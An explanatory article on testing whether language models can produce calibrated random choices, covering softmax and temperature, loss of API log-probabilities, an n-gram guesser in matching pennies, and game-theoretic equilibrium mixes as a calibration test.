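# Testing whether language models can generate calibrated random outputs

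## Random choice in language models and in games

A large language model is a program that takes in a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Each step normally involves a random draw, so the same question can get different answers, and one might expect a model to simulate a fair coin well. To test this, researchers ask models for coin flips, random numbers or moves in simple games, and compare the answers with what a properly random source would give.

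Random choices from a model have practical uses. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, points to shops that time their sales at random so that rivals and shoppers cannot anticipate prices, and to random audits, which deter evasion. AI agents are starting to make decisions like these. Anyone who uses a model to simulate dice or a population of customers also needs the outcomes in the right proportions. Random choice is also fairer when several options are equally good. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, imagine a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Each diner would get a good recommendation and notice nothing wrong, but the other restaurants would lose customers.

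### From a prompt to a token

A model works with tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the vocabulary at 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. Given a prompt, the model computes a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

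$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are the next-token probabilities. The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred draws.

Temperature is a setting $T$ that divides every score before the softmax, turning $z_i$ into $z_i/T$. Suppose only "Heads" and "Tails" have any appreciable probability, and the score for "Heads" is one point higher. The model then answers "Heads" 88 percent of the time at $T=0.5$, 73 percent at $T=1$, and 62 percent at $T=2$. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature therefore reduces a bias towards heads but never fully removes it, and it pushes the answers towards an even split even when the prompt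 specifies different odds.

Many current models first write out a stretch of reasoning and only then answer, which complicates the picture. The probability of the final token now depends on the reasoning before it, and the probability of heads for the whole process is an average over every piece of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{heads}\mid r)$$

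A model could be almost certain of its last token on every run and still simulate a fair coin, if its reasoning leads to heads half the time. Someone who looked only at the last token's probabilities would wrongly conclude that the model's choice was not random.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. This second stage changes the model's output probabilities as well as its conversational style. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on picking a number from a range, and in all 15 usable pairs the choices were less uniform after tuning.

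### Why outsiders often see only the answers

Anyone can read the next-token probabilities of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, by running it on their own hardware. Customers' programs send prompts to commercial models and receive answers through an interface called an API, and the company decides what the API returns. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which models return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for up to 20 of the most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Gemini 3.0 Pro did not. Anthropic's Claude has never returned them.

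Model providers are also phasing out the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers not to set temperature or request log-probabilities when a model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra always reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature. Google ignores the setting starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error for it in future models.

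The companies say little about why. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision, and was told only that the system was working as intended. The best-documented motive is security. A model computes its tens of thousands of scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider who collects enough of the scores can work out the length of that list and then recover the matrix, up to some symmetries. For under $20, they extracted the whole matrix from each of two small OpenAI models. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Log-probabilities can also help an attacker reconstruct a hidden prompt, a threat that *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token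 Distributions* (2025) examines. Similar worries may explain the later withdrawals, but that is a guess.

The remaining option is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions repeated sampling as a fallback for closed models, though it requires many calls instead of one. A statistic that a tester computes only from the choices is an outcome-level measure, which is now the only kind available for several of the leading commercial models.

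### Calibration to the context

Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and takes out a marble. What color is it? The numbers fix the chances at 98/197 for blue and 99/197 for red, or 49.7 and 50.3 percent. In this example, from Lovering and colleagues, a model is calibrated to the context if its probabilities for the next words "blue" and "red" stand in that ratio. In general, let the context $C$ give the options $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and let $\pi_i = m(t_i \mid C)$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to option $t_i$. Calibration then requires

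$$\pi_i \propto p_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The condition only requires proportionality because the sentence can continue with words that are not among the options, and these take up some of the probability. The standard is still demanding. GPT-4o, for example, gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent.

GPT-4o's behavior is defensible when a prompt asks for a best guess, because red is slightly likelier and a model that always says "red" will be right slightly more often than one that answers at random. This reasoning does not apply when the prompt asks for a random draw, and Lovering and colleagues did instruct the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers. They present calibration to the context as a normative assumption and accept that it is not always desirable. For example, they set aside hyperbole, where a writer does not mean the number literally.

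In machine learning, "calibration" more commonly refers to confidence. A model is calibrated in that sense if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Such a model can still fail to produce calibrated random outputs. Suppose a model is shown many bags like Tommy's and always answers "red", adding that it is 50.3 percent sure. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but its answers are useless as random draws. Something similar happens in practice. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told in its prompt that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time will repeat the figure correctly if asked, but the probabilities from which it samples don't match it.

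### The right frequencies, and independence

For a single flip, calibration to the context is all that anyone can ask for. A series of flips has to meet two requirements before it counts as random. Each option must come up at the right rate in the long run, and the choices must be independent, which means that knowing all the earlier ones gives no help in guessing the next. For a fair coin,

$$P(x_t = \text{H} \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

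whatever the earlier flips $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ were.

If a model simulating fair coin flips answers HTHTHT, exactly half of its answers are heads, but anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict that the next answer will be H. This link between one choice and earlier ones is called serial dependence. A fair coin also produces HTHTHT in one of every 64 runs of six flips on average, as often as any other particular sequence, so the evidence against the model comes from the pattern continuing. Flips can also be independent but have the wrong frequencies. For example, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten can have independent flips, but it doesn't satisfy a prompt that asks for a fair coin.

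Real models alternate like this. Foster asked six models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of the six picked the letter named in the instruction between 49 and 55 percent of the time, close to the requested 50 percent. They achieved this balance by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch in about half.

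How a test is set up determines which requirement a model can fail. If the tester opens a new conversation for every flip, each draw starts from the same prompt, so only the frequencies can be wrong. Within one conversation, the earlier answers are part of the prompt and can shift the probabilities of the next one. Results from one set-up therefore may not apply to the other. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, with 11 models and 15 target distributions, in which asking for a batch of numbers gave different results from asking for each number in a separate call.

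Both requirements differ from variety. If a prompt describes a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, a calibrated model will say "heads" nearly every time, and more varied answers would be worse. The sequence HTHTHT has as much variety as two options allow, but it is predictable. The large literature on how instruction tuning makes models' writing more uniform is useful here as a hint about where problems may lie. But raising a model's temperature, for example, could make its answers more varied while moving them further from the probabilities in the prompt.

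### Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors

Some games punish a predictable player, which makes them useful for testing. In matching pennies two players each choose heads or tails and reveal their choices at the same moment. The guesser wins if the two choices match, and the misleader wins if they differ. The winner gains one point and the loser gives up one:

| | Guesser picks heads | Guesser picks tails |
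|---|---|---|
| **Misleader picks heads** | guesser +1, misleader −1 | guesser −1, misleader +1 |
| **Misleader picks tails** | guesser −1, misleader +1 | guesser +1, misleader −1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gains one point and the loser loses one. If both players make the same move, neither player's score changes.

A pure strategy fixes one move, such as "always heads". In a mixed strategy, the player chooses at random with set probabilities, such as 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, it is not an equilibrium for both players to choose heads, because the misleader would do better with tails.

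Neither matching pennies nor rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium in pure strategies, and each has exactly one in mixed strategies. In the equilibrium mix for matching pennies, both players choose heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. In the equilibrium mix for rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each of the three moves with probability 1/3.

The equilibrium mix describes a single round. Over many rounds, playing heads and tails in the right proportions is not enough, because an opponent can study past choices and find a pattern. For example, a misleader who keeps alternating between heads and tails plays each equally often, as the mix requires, but will lose every round once the guesser notices the alternation.

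## The prediction game: a model against an n-gram guesser

In matching pennies, a misleader who alternates between heads and tails loses only if the guesser notices the pattern, and a short program can detect it. Lovering and colleagues used such a program to compare models with people. They took most of their measurements, including the ones with Tommy's marbles, from next-token probabilities, which they couldn't get from people. So they had both models and people play against the program and counted how often it guessed right. They first described the game in a draft of the paper, *Are Language Model Logits Calibrated?* (2024), and moved it to an appendix in the version they published in July 2025.

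A game lasts 100 rounds. The model is the misleader and submits heads or tails in each round. The guesser tries to predict each choice using only the misleader's earlier choices. The misleader's win rate is the share of rounds in which the guess is wrong. Lovering's team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 and averaged each model's results over 100 games. For comparison, ten volunteers played 44 games in total, and a random number generator in Python supplied pseudorandom sequences.

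### Earlier guessers, human and mechanical

The names "misleader" and "guesser" come from *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle* (Eliaz and Rubinstein, 2011). The title refers to a schoolboy in Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" who wins all the marbles in his school by guessing whether other boys are holding an odd or an even number. Eliaz and Rubinstein paired students at New York University for 24 rounds. In each round the misleader picked 0 or 1, and the guesser then tried to guess the number. Both players could see all earlier rounds on a screen, and each earned 50 cents for every round they won.

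If either player had kept to the equilibrium mix, the guesser would have won half the rounds on average. Across 55 pairs, guessers won 52.6 percent of rounds. They finished ahead in 28 pairs, behind in 16, and tied in 11. Eliaz and Rubinstein point out that even a small edge takes a good deal of bias to produce. If both players favored the same number and each independently chose it 60 percent of the time, the guesser would win only 52 percent of rounds ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$).

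The wording of the game also seemed to matter. When the players were called "odd" and "even" instead, the even player, who wins if the two numbers match, won 54.2 percent of rounds. In another version, the players chose letters that combined into short words, so neither was trying to match the other. The second player then won 51.1 percent of rounds, too close to half to rule out chance.

Machines were already playing the guesser in the 1950s, when David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, each built a penny-matching machine from electrical relays at Bell Laboratories. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956), presents his machine as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment. He thought such computers might be valuable to a telephone company with many different customers.

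Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software. Shannon's simpler machine distinguished eight situations by whether the opponent had won each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice between them. If the opponent had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, by changing their choice or repeating it, the machine predicted that reaction again. Otherwise it guessed at random. Hagelbarger's machine also used eight situations, but it kept a running count for each and relied on the count more if the machine had recently been winning in that situation.

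When the Bell Labs engineers connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got almost the same score, 55.8 to 44.2, averaged over ten simulated games of 100 rounds. They also wrote a predictor that searches the whole game for the longest earlier stretch of play that matches the most recent rounds. It beat both older machines but needed time to learn. In several games it was behind after 50 rounds, but by round 200 it was ahead in all of them.

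The n-gram guesser is based directly on "Not so random", a 2019 web page by Ilya Perederiy. Visitors repeatedly press one of two keys while a program tries to predict the next press. FlowingData's *A game to test your ability to pick random numbers* (2019) quotes Perederiy's explanation. The program keeps two counters for every possible sequence of five presses, one for each key that might come next, and predicts the key with the higher count. Perederiy ran it 100,000 times on sets of 200 computer-generated random presses. It guessed right 50 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so if it predicts more than 57 percent of a visitor's presses, the result probably isn't due to chance.

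Visitors to the page play for imaginary money. According to Hackaday's *How random is random* (2019), a player loses $1 when the program guesses correctly and wins $1.05 when it guesses wrong, so a random player should come out slightly ahead. The program's accuracy tended to rise with the number of presses, except in sessions of 1,000 presses or more, where Perederiy suspected that visitors had used a random number generator.

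### How the guesser chooses

An n-gram is a run of $n$ items. An n-gram guesser takes the player's last $n$ choices, called the context, and looks up what usually followed the same run earlier in the game. Lovering and colleagues found that most values of $n$ from 1 to 5 did about equally well, and they reported results for $n=4$. They also printed the code, so anyone can follow a game by hand.

There are 16 possible contexts of four choices, from HHHH to TTTT. Before each guess, the program goes through the game so far and looks at every stretch of five consecutive choices. The first four are a context and the fifth is its continuation. Let $N_c(\text{H})$ and $N_c(\text{T})$ be the number of times that heads and tails have followed context $c$. If $c$ is now the latest context, the guess is

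$$
g = \begin{cases} \text{T} & \text{if } N_c(\text{T}) > N_c(\text{H}) \\ \text{H} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Ties therefore go to heads, including the tie at zero when a context is new. A comment in the code lists other ways to break a tie: pick the side that is more common overall, fall back on a shorter context, or choose at random. The relay machines chose at random when they had no basis for a prediction.

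The program needs separate rules for the first five rounds because it can't count a context of four choices until five choices have been recorded. It guesses heads in round 1 and the opposite of the misleader's first choice in round 2. It uses contexts of one, two and three choices in rounds 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and contexts of four from round 6 onwards.

The shorter contexts have very little effect on the program's guesses. In each of rounds 3 to 6, the program has a recorded continuation for only one context, and the latest context can match it only if all the choices so far have been the same. So in these rounds the program guesses tails if the player has chosen only tails, and heads otherwise.

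After that, the program never returns to a shorter context. If the latest four choices are a run it hasn't seen before, it guesses heads. This can happen at most 15 times from round 6 onwards, since each of the 16 contexts is new only once and the program has already counted the one that opened the game. The program also uses no randomness, so a misleader who had the code could work out each guess in advance, choose the opposite, and win all 100 rounds.

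### Three games by hand

A misleader who always chooses tails wins only the first 2 of 100 rounds, a win rate of 0.02. The program guesses heads in round 1. In round 2 it guesses the opposite of the misleader's first choice, which is heads again. By round 3, tails has followed tails once, so the program guesses tails and is right for the rest of the game. A misleader who always chooses heads wins only round 2, a win rate of 0.01.

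A player who strictly alternates, starting with heads (HTHTHT...), plays exactly half heads but still gets a win rate of 0.02, the same as the player who always chooses tails. The program's two opening rules happen to fit this player, so it gets rounds 1 and 2 right. In rounds 3 to 6 it has no useful counts and guesses heads each time, which is wrong only in rounds 4 and 6. In round 7 the latest context is HTHT. The game opened with the same four choices, and heads came next, so the program correctly guesses heads. In round 8 the context is THTH, which was followed by tails earlier, so the program correctly guesses tails. Only these two contexts come up from then on, and the program makes no more mistakes.

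A less regular player is harder to catch. Suppose a misleader opens with HTTHTHTTHTTH:

| Round | Latest context | What followed it before | Guess | Choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | opening rule | H | H | guesser |
| 2 | H | opening rule | T | T | guesser |
| 3 | T | nothing yet | H | T | misleader |
| 4 | TT | nothing yet | H | H | guesser |
| 5 | TTH | nothing yet | H | T | misleader |
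| 6 | TTHT | nothing yet | H | H | guesser |
| 7 | THTH | nothing yet | H | T | misleader |
| 8 | HTHT | nothing yet | H | T | misleader |
| 9 | THTT | nothing yet | H | H | guesser |
| 10 | HTTH | tails once | T | T | guesser |
| 11 | TTHT | heads once | H | T | misleader |
| 12 | THTT | heads once | H | H | guesser |

The misleader wins 5 of the 12 rounds, a win rate of 0.42. But the guesser doesn't base a guess on a count until round 10, so before then its score depends only on how the misleader's choices happen to match the built-in guesses. In round 11 the count leads to a wrong guess, because heads followed TTHT the first time but tails follows it this time. The count for TTHT is now one each, so the guesser will guess heads the next time TTHT comes up.

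A game of 100 rounds gives the program more data, but still not much. With a context of four, it makes 95 guesses, and each of the 16 contexts comes up about six times if the misleader's choices are spread evenly over them.

### Results for models and people

Lovering and colleagues reported each player's win rate and the share of sequences that passed the Wald–Wolfowitz runs test, which checks whether a player switches between heads and tails about as often as someone making independent choices would. A sequence passes if the test fails to reject independence at the 5 percent level, which doesn't prove that the sequence is random.

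| Player | Win rate | Sequences passing the runs test |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | 0.50 | 98% |
| Human volunteers | 0.33 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 43% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.33 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 19% |

All three models were clearly more predictable than the random number generator and about as predictable as the volunteers. The program guessed right in two thirds of its rounds against GPT-4-turbo, the same share as against people. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, did best on both measures.

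Win rate and runs-test pass rate rank the players differently. GPT-4-turbo and the volunteers had the same win rate, but GPT-4-turbo's sequences passed the runs test more than three times as often. GPT-4o was harder to predict than GPT-4-turbo, but its sequences passed less often. This can happen because the runs test measures only how often a player switches, while the guesser can also use a preference for one side or a longer pattern.

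The models' figures come from games in which the prompt explained the rules and told the model to be random. The volunteers had the same instruction. Without it, according to the published paper, the models' performance fell to near zero. The 2024 draft has the numbers:

| Model | Win rate without the instruction | Win rate with it | Passing the runs test without it | Passing with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
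| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 31% | 43% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.36 | 8% | 19% |

"Near zero" fairly describes the win rates of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 still won about a quarter of its rounds. A player who always chose tails would get the same 0.02 as GPT-4-turbo, and so would one who strictly alternated, so we can't tell from the win rate alone what the model was doing. The two newer models varied their choices when one sentence in the prompt instructed them to, so most of their predictability in this condition can't be due to an inability to do so.

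The human benchmark is rough. The ten volunteers all had technical backgrounds, so they may have had a better idea than most people of what a random sequence looks like. Each played up to ten games, so one volunteer could account for almost a quarter of the 44. The standard error of the human win rate would be less than 0.01 if all 4,400 rounds were independent, but rounds played by the same person are not, and the table has no margins of error. The gap between 0.33 for people and 0.36 for GPT-4o is too small to conclude that GPT-4o plays better. People and models differ more on the runs test, which only about 3 of the 44 human games passed.

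The volunteers also did much worse than the students in New York, who won 47.4 percent of their rounds as misleaders. The most obvious difference is that the volunteers played against a program and the students played against other people. A program that counts every run of four probably finds more of the patterns in someone's choices than another person does. But the students also played for money, and their games were only 24 rounds long, which gave a guesser less time to learn.

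### Details missing from the paper

Lovering and colleagues printed the prompts for their other experiments but not for this one, and several details of the game are unclear, most importantly what information the model was given between rounds. The guesser uses only the misleader's choices, so it could score a finished list of 100 flips just as well as a live game. The model might have written such a list in one reply, or made one choice at a time with its earlier choices in the prompt. It might also have been given the guesses and the score.

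A model that sees only its own earlier choices is continuing a sequence, while one that also sees the guesses can react to them, for example by switching sides after a loss. If the model saw no earlier rounds, the guesser could beat chance only if the model preferred one side.

There is some evidence that models react to results. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, and the prompt for each move included the rounds already played. The instruction-tuned models tended to be more deterministic after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern. The opponent was much stronger than an n-gram guesser because it had access to the model's probabilities for every move.

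The comparison between the two prompts is also hard to interpret because the published paper doesn't make clear whether the second prompt still explained the rules. The paper mentions the rules and the instruction to be random together, then reports that performance dropped without them. If the second prompt did explain the rules, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o failed to work out that a misleader should be unpredictable. Otherwise, they may not have known that anyone was trying to guess their choices, and answering "heads" every time would be less of a failure.

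A smaller uncertainty is the length of the games. The win rates are averages over games of "up to" 100 rounds, so some games may have been shorter. Those games would give more weight to the early rounds, when the guesser has almost no data. It is also unclear what the volunteers could see as they played.

### Newer models

The versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the table date from January to August 2024, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the game with models from 2025 or 2026, so the win rates apply only to older models.

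The research team returned to the marbles in *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), with 10,000 new examples per model. The paper comes from Kensho, the company where Lovering works. GPT-5.2 always favored the color with more marbles, however small the difference, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the color that the prompt named first. OpenAI returned GPT-5.2's probabilities only with reasoning switched off, so that model's result doesn't extend to how it usually answers. The result also doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would play over 100 rounds, with its own earlier choices in view and an opponent looking for patterns.

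*Failure to Mix* (2025) gave newer models a single round of matching pennies. The model played the side that wins by matching, and a match on heads was worth more than a match on tails. When the researchers varied the game, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped abruptly from one choice to the other instead of gradually changing how often they chose each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 behaved less simply, but they didn't follow the correct mix either.

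Foster tested models from 2026 on a game, one version of which has the same equilibrium as ordinary matching pennies. He explained the payoffs in the prompt and told the models to think step by step before answering, but did not ask them to choose at random. In the role that wins by matching, they nearly always picked the option listed first. Three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, each did so in at least 1,432 of 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 348 to 355 of 360.

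A model that kept this up as the misleader, with the options always in the same order, would lose nearly every round from the third onwards. That would be close to what GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did without the instruction to be random. But Foster started a new conversation for each choice, and a model whose conversation already contains nine heads in a row may well choose tails next.

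## Why equilibrium play can serve as a test of calibration

A model that always picks the first option listed is making a mistake only if a good player would have randomized. In matching pennies, game theory prescribes exact probabilities for each option, so testers can compare a model's choices with them. The mathematics is well established, but drawing conclusions about calibration from this comparison requires several assumptions, and some common set-ups violate them.

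### The equilibrium mix in matching pennies

Suppose the misleader chooses heads with probability $p$. The guesser gains a point for a match and loses one otherwise, so the guesser's expected score per round is

$$\text{heads: } p-(1-p)=2p-1, \qquad \text{tails: } (1-p)-p=1-2p.$$

If $p$ is above 1/2, the guesser does best by always choosing heads. But the misleader would then do better by always choosing tails, so this can't be an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out any $p$ below 1/2. So the guesser's two moves must earn the same, which requires $2p-1=1-2p$, so $p=1/2$. Game theorists call this equality the indifference condition. Swapping the roles shows that the guesser must also choose heads with probability 1/2.

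Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, reach the same figure of 1/2 by considering a player who wants to limit losses. The opponent has a move with a positive expected score at every value of $p$ except 1/2.

An even mix protects the misleader against every possible guesser. If the guesser picks heads with probability $q$, the misleader wins with probability

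$$\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is. The guesser can study the whole history of the game and change $q$ every round, but this makes no difference as long as the misleader's next flip is independent of everything the guesser knows. The misleader can still lose a particular match through bad luck, but will win half the rounds on average.

This is a special case of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, with finitely many moves. Every such game has a value $v$. One player has a mix that earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and the other has a mix that limits that player's average gain to at most $v$. In matching pennies, $v$ is zero. However, a misleader who mixes evenly gives up the chance to exploit a predictable guesser, and wins only half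 the rounds on average even against one who says "heads" every time.

### A game with unequal prizes

In 2001 the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published experiments on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, which Foster adapted for language models. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match, which means Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's:

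| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $ku,\ u$ | $u,\ 2u$ |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $u,\ 2u$ | $2u,\ u$ |

Here $u$ is a base prize, such as \$10, and $k$ increases Row's prize for Top and Left. Foster set $k$ to 2, 4 or 8.

Let $r$ be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's expected prize is $ru+2(1-r)u=(2-r)u$ for Left and $2ru+(1-r)u=(1+r)u$ for Right. Column is indifferent when these are equal:

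$$2-r=1+r \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\tfrac12.$$

Now let $c$ be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects $cku+(1-c)u$ from Top and $cu+2(1-c)u$ from Bottom, so Row is indifferent when

$$1+(k-1)c=2-c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\tfrac1k.$$

Row must therefore play Top half the time at every $k$, and Column must play Left with probability 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8 when $k$ is 2, 4 or 8. These probabilities don't depend on the base prize, which cancels out.

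A bigger prize for Row changes only Column's equilibrium behavior. Take $u=\$10$ and $k=8$. If Column still played Left half the time, Top would earn Row \$45 on average and Bottom only \$15, so Row would always play Top. Column should then switch to Right, which pays \$20 instead of \$10. Column can settle on a mix only if Left is rare enough that Top loses its advantage. This happens when Column plays Left with probability 1/8, where both of Row's moves earn \$18.75. Row's own mix stays the same because it has to keep Column indifferent, and Column's prizes don't depend on $k$.

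Each player's equilibrium mix therefore depends on the opponent's prizes, though intuitively it would depend on the player's own. Both the people in Goeree and Holt's experiment and the models in Foster's chose Top far too often when its prize was large.

### From equilibrium to calibration

Lovering and colleagues make the connection to calibration very briefly. They note that both players act randomly at equilibrium, and that a calibrated model could easily do so. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

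1. The game fixes the probabilities that a player should use.
2. The model understands the game and aims at those probabilities.
3. The choices that the tester records are draws from the model's own probabilities.

If all of this is true and the choices differ from the target by more than chance can explain, the model is miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities differ from those the context implies.

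A player can do well at the game without being calibrated. Lovering's team list three possible explanations for good play. The player could have calibrated probabilities and sample from them, have uncalibrated probabilities but use some internal random process, or follow a systematic rule whose results look random. Neither the models nor the volunteers played well, so the team didn't have to decide between these explanations.

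Sampling settings can also break the link between a model's probabilities and its recorded choices. Suppose a model playing Column at $k=8$ gives Left exactly the right probability, 1/8, and answers with a single token. At a temperature of 0.5, the softmax in effect squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so the model picks Left with probability

$$\frac{(1/8)^2}{(1/8)^2+(7/8)^2}=\frac{1}{50}.$$

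A tester who saw Left in 2 percent of answers would wrongly blame the model. No temperature above zero changes an exact 50/50 split, so ordinary matching pennies avoids this problem. Foster used a temperature of 1 for the main results and, on the open-weight models, switched off the settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. The companies that run the commercial models don't disclose all their settings.

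### Whether there is one right mix

A game's prizes don't determine the chance of heads the way the numbers of marbles in Tommy's bag determine the chance of drawing a red one. The equilibrium mix is advice to a player, based on the assumptions that both players care only about their own prizes and that each expects the other to reason equally well.

In ordinary matching pennies these assumptions about the opponent hardly matter, because von Neumann's guarantee is a reason to mix evenly against anyone. The guarantee does not support equilibrium play in the asymmetric game when $k$ is above 2, because the game is then no longer equivalent to a zero-sum game. A Column who plays Left half the time earns $1.5u$ on average whatever Row does, which is also what Column earns at equilibrium. If Column instead uses the equilibrium mix for $k=8$ and Row always plays Bottom, Column earns only $1.125u$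 on average. A cautious Column therefore has a good reason to play Left half the time instead of the equilibrium mix. By a similar calculation, Row's safest mix is to play Top with probability $1/k$, well below the equilibrium probability of one half.

A player might also care about the other player's earnings. At $k=8$, the combination of Top and Left pays the two players a total of $9u$, while every other outcome pays them a total of $3u$. Foster's prompt listed the earnings but didn't include an instruction for the models to maximize their own, and some models playing Column cited joint earnings as a reason to choose Left. Choosing Left for that reason may be a poor way to win, but it isn't evidence that a model can't produce the right probabilities.

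### No reward for mixing

Even if the equilibrium mix is the right target, a model may have no reason to aim at it, because both moves earn the same at equilibrium by construction. Against a guesser who flips a fair coin, a misleader who says "heads" in every round will win half the rounds, as will one who also flips a coin. A model could solve the game correctly, expect the opponent to do the same, and then pick heads because it has to pick something. Foster found almost exactly this pattern in some replies.

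Pavlovic and colleagues illustrate the problem with two players, Alice and Bob. If Bob believes that Alice will randomize whatever he does, he can play any sequence, including heads every time. Alice can reason the same way about Bob. Both may then stop randomizing. Their expected winnings stay at zero, but one of them will now almost surely beat the other.

Bob has a reason to randomize only if Alice looks for patterns and acts on them. How random he has to be depends on how thoroughly she looks. Counting pairs of consecutive choices exposes strict alternation but misses some longer patterns. Even counting strings of every length can miss a pattern. Pavlovic's team give the example of the sequence 011011100101..., made by writing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, one after another. In the long run every string of a given length appears equally often, yet anyone who knows the rule can predict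 each digit.

A one-shot prompt gives the model even less reason to randomize. Foster's prompt described a single decision and said that the two players would not interact again. No single answer can look wrong, because a calibrated distribution that gives every option some probability can produce any of them, as Lovering and colleagues note about calibration in general. The tester can see the pattern only by comparing answers from many separate conversations.

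A good reply to this objection is that a fixed choice can be harmless in one conversation but a serious weakness across thousands. Game theorists sometimes interpret a mixed strategy as a description of a population. If half the people in a town always choose heads and the other half always choose tails, a stranger who plays a random resident faces even odds, though nobody in the town flips a coin. Copies of one model that receive the same prompt can't form such a population without some randomness, because they would all choose the same side. An opponent who has played one copy could then beat the rest. Foster raises this risk for companies that delegate decisions to AI agents, because experience against one agent may help an opponent against others that run on the same model.

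### Weak opponents

A player who keeps to the equilibrium mix also gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin and Google DeepMind measured how well models exploit such mistakes. They had four models from 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, with 20 games of 300 rounds for each pairing. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. With these scores, the equilibrium mix is still 1/3 for each move, and a player who uses it averages two thirds of a point per round against any opponent.

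Seven of the programs followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time. One of the simplest rules was to play whatever beat the program's own last move, going from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A player who spots this rule can choose scissors after the program plays rock, rock after paper, and paper after scissors. This wins about nine rounds in ten and earns an average of at least 2.6 points per round, about four times as much as the equilibrium mix.

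The winner's moves also follow a cycle. Each move comes up about a third of the time, as the equilibrium mix requires, but the order is almost completely predictable. A tester who looked only at these moves would find severe serial dependence and might conclude that the player couldn't randomize, when it was playing well.

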